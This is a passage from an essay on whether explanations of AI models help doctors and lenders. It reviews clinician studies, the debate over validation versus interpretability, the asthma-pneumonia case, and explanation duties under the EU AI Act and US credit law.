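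Two studies with specialists had better results. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,020 assessments by radiologists. Accuracy was 7.2% higher when a language model explained its diagnosis step by step than when it gave no explanation. A list of alternative diagnoses did not have the same benefit. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which eight sleep specialists marked brief awakenings in overnight recordings. When the specialists used the AI to review their finished work, their median performance was about 30% better with explanations than without them, but reviewing this way took longer. Like the third apartment experiment, this suggests that people should form their own judgement first.

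Nicolson and colleagues' study was too small to settle the matter. Ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw a model's prediction, and to 14.3 when they also saw similar images as an explanation. The further improvement with explanations was not statistically significant. If we treat the two stages as independent, as the researchers did, its 95% interval runs from about four days worse to nearly seven days better. Explanations made the clinicians more confident in their estimates but did not make them trust the model more. The model alone had an error of 9.4 days.

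That study also shows why some favourable statistics should be interpreted carefully. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, 23 of 34 studies reported that AI with explanations improved diagnosis. Some of those studies compared clinicians who had both AI predictions and explanations with clinicians who had neither, so the gain may have come mostly from the predictions.

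An earlier experiment is closer to the asthma case. Clinicians had to decide whether patients with respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to Michigan Engineering, their accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a reasonably accurate model's predictions with heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray it used, a larger gain than with the predictions alone. But a systematically biased model lowered their accuracy, and Healthcare Dive reports that explanations did not significantly help.

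Most of these explanations accompanied neural networks or language models and may not have shown how the model reached its answer, whereas a short tree does show how it reaches its own. But in the apartment experiments, people missed the model's mistake even when they could see its coefficients, which described the model completely and accurately.

### The case for putting validation first

Critics of this argument hold that proven performance should count for more than readability. The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors have long used treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and evidence that it helped patients justified this. *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner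 and Beam, 2021) calls for thorough validation, both where a model was developed and elsewhere, as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations.

On this view, if a black box saves more patients than a readable model, a hospital that rejects the black box lets people die for the sake of an explanation. The experiments above support the critics in one respect, because clinicians who see explanations do not reliably catch a model's mistakes. Many clinicians may not want explanations either. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, most clinicians interviewed about software that reads heart traces did not particularly want to know how an algorithm reached its result if its accuracy was high.

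The pneumonia network is a difficult case for this view. It would have passed a test on past records, including those from other hospitals that treated asthma in the same way. Doctors accepted aspirin because of what happened to patients who took it. The equivalent for a risk model is a trial in which its predictions determine who goes home, and that trial would have endangered patients with asthma.

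The trial might also have missed the problem. Suppose it had 2,000 patients, 60 of them with asthma, and the network prevented 20 deaths among patients without asthma but caused six among those with it. The trial would look like a success because there would be 14 fewer deaths overall. Doctors might not notice the pattern in daily use either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians used an AI system that wrongly sorted fictitious patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment, and they struggled to learn from results that contradicted it.

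*Stop comparing spells* also defends giving doctors explanations at the bedside. If a model gives a stable-looking patient a 73% risk of sepsis, the doctor needs to know whether it is responding to early deterioration or to a quirk of its training data. That is reasonable to want, but the experiments give only mixed evidence that doctors can use an explanation to tell the difference.

There is better evidence for examining a model before anyone uses it, and a hospital can do that and then run a trial. The two views conflict only when the readable model is clearly less accurate, as on the 1990s data set, where its AUC was 0.77 and the network's was 0.86. In that case, the hospital could train a readable model alongside the network to look for misleading patterns in the records. This would have exposed the asthma problem, but the network might have learned other harmful patterns that the readable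 model was too simple to show.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats AI in many medical devices, and many systems that assess creditworthiness or the risk of reoffending, as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can override the system and are aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. None of these articles requires an interpretable model or sets a minimum fidelity for explanations.

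The duties in Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act already entitles people to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons, and saying only that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored.

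This does not require an interpretable model either, but an additive one makes compliance easier. Under the commentary, the lender may name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just qualified. Suppose those people average 60 points for debt and 45 for payment history, and the applicant has 35 and 40. She is 25 points short on debt and 5 on payment history, so debt is the first reason. A black box has no such points, so the lender has to estimate what each factor contributed. If the lender takes the reasons from a surrogate like the one that tested age instead of credit history, the notice will give a reason that the lender never used.
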